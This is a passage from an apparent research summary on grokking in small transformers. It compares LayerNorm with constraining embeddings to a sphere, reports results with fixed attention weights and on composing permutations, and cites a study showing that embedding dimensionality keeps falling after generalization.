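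In another variant, Yildirim kept LayerNorm but fixed the attention weights at one third for each of the three input tokens. All ten networks reached 100% accuracy without the long delay. Networks on the sphere also succeeded in all ten runs with fixed attention, but only six reached 100% when training penalized large weights. Restricting vector length is therefore not the only way to speed up learning on this task. The order of the two numbers doesn't matter, so the network can add their vectors and doesn't need variable attention weights.

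The sphere did not help on a task where order does matter, combining two rearrangements of five objects. The LayerNorm networks generalized in eight of ten runs. The networks on the sphere fit their training data perfectly but never generalized, so their results leave open whether the sphere would preserve a linear code for the answer.

Normalization also affects when a network's representations settle. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured how many directions the embeddings effectively use in networks trained on modular arithmetic. This number falls during training. In a transformer without LayerNorm, 87% of the fall had happened by the time the network generalized. Adding only LayerNorm reduced this to 25%. If we compared the two networks as soon as each generalized, we would therefore mistake a difference in timing for a difference in the final representation.
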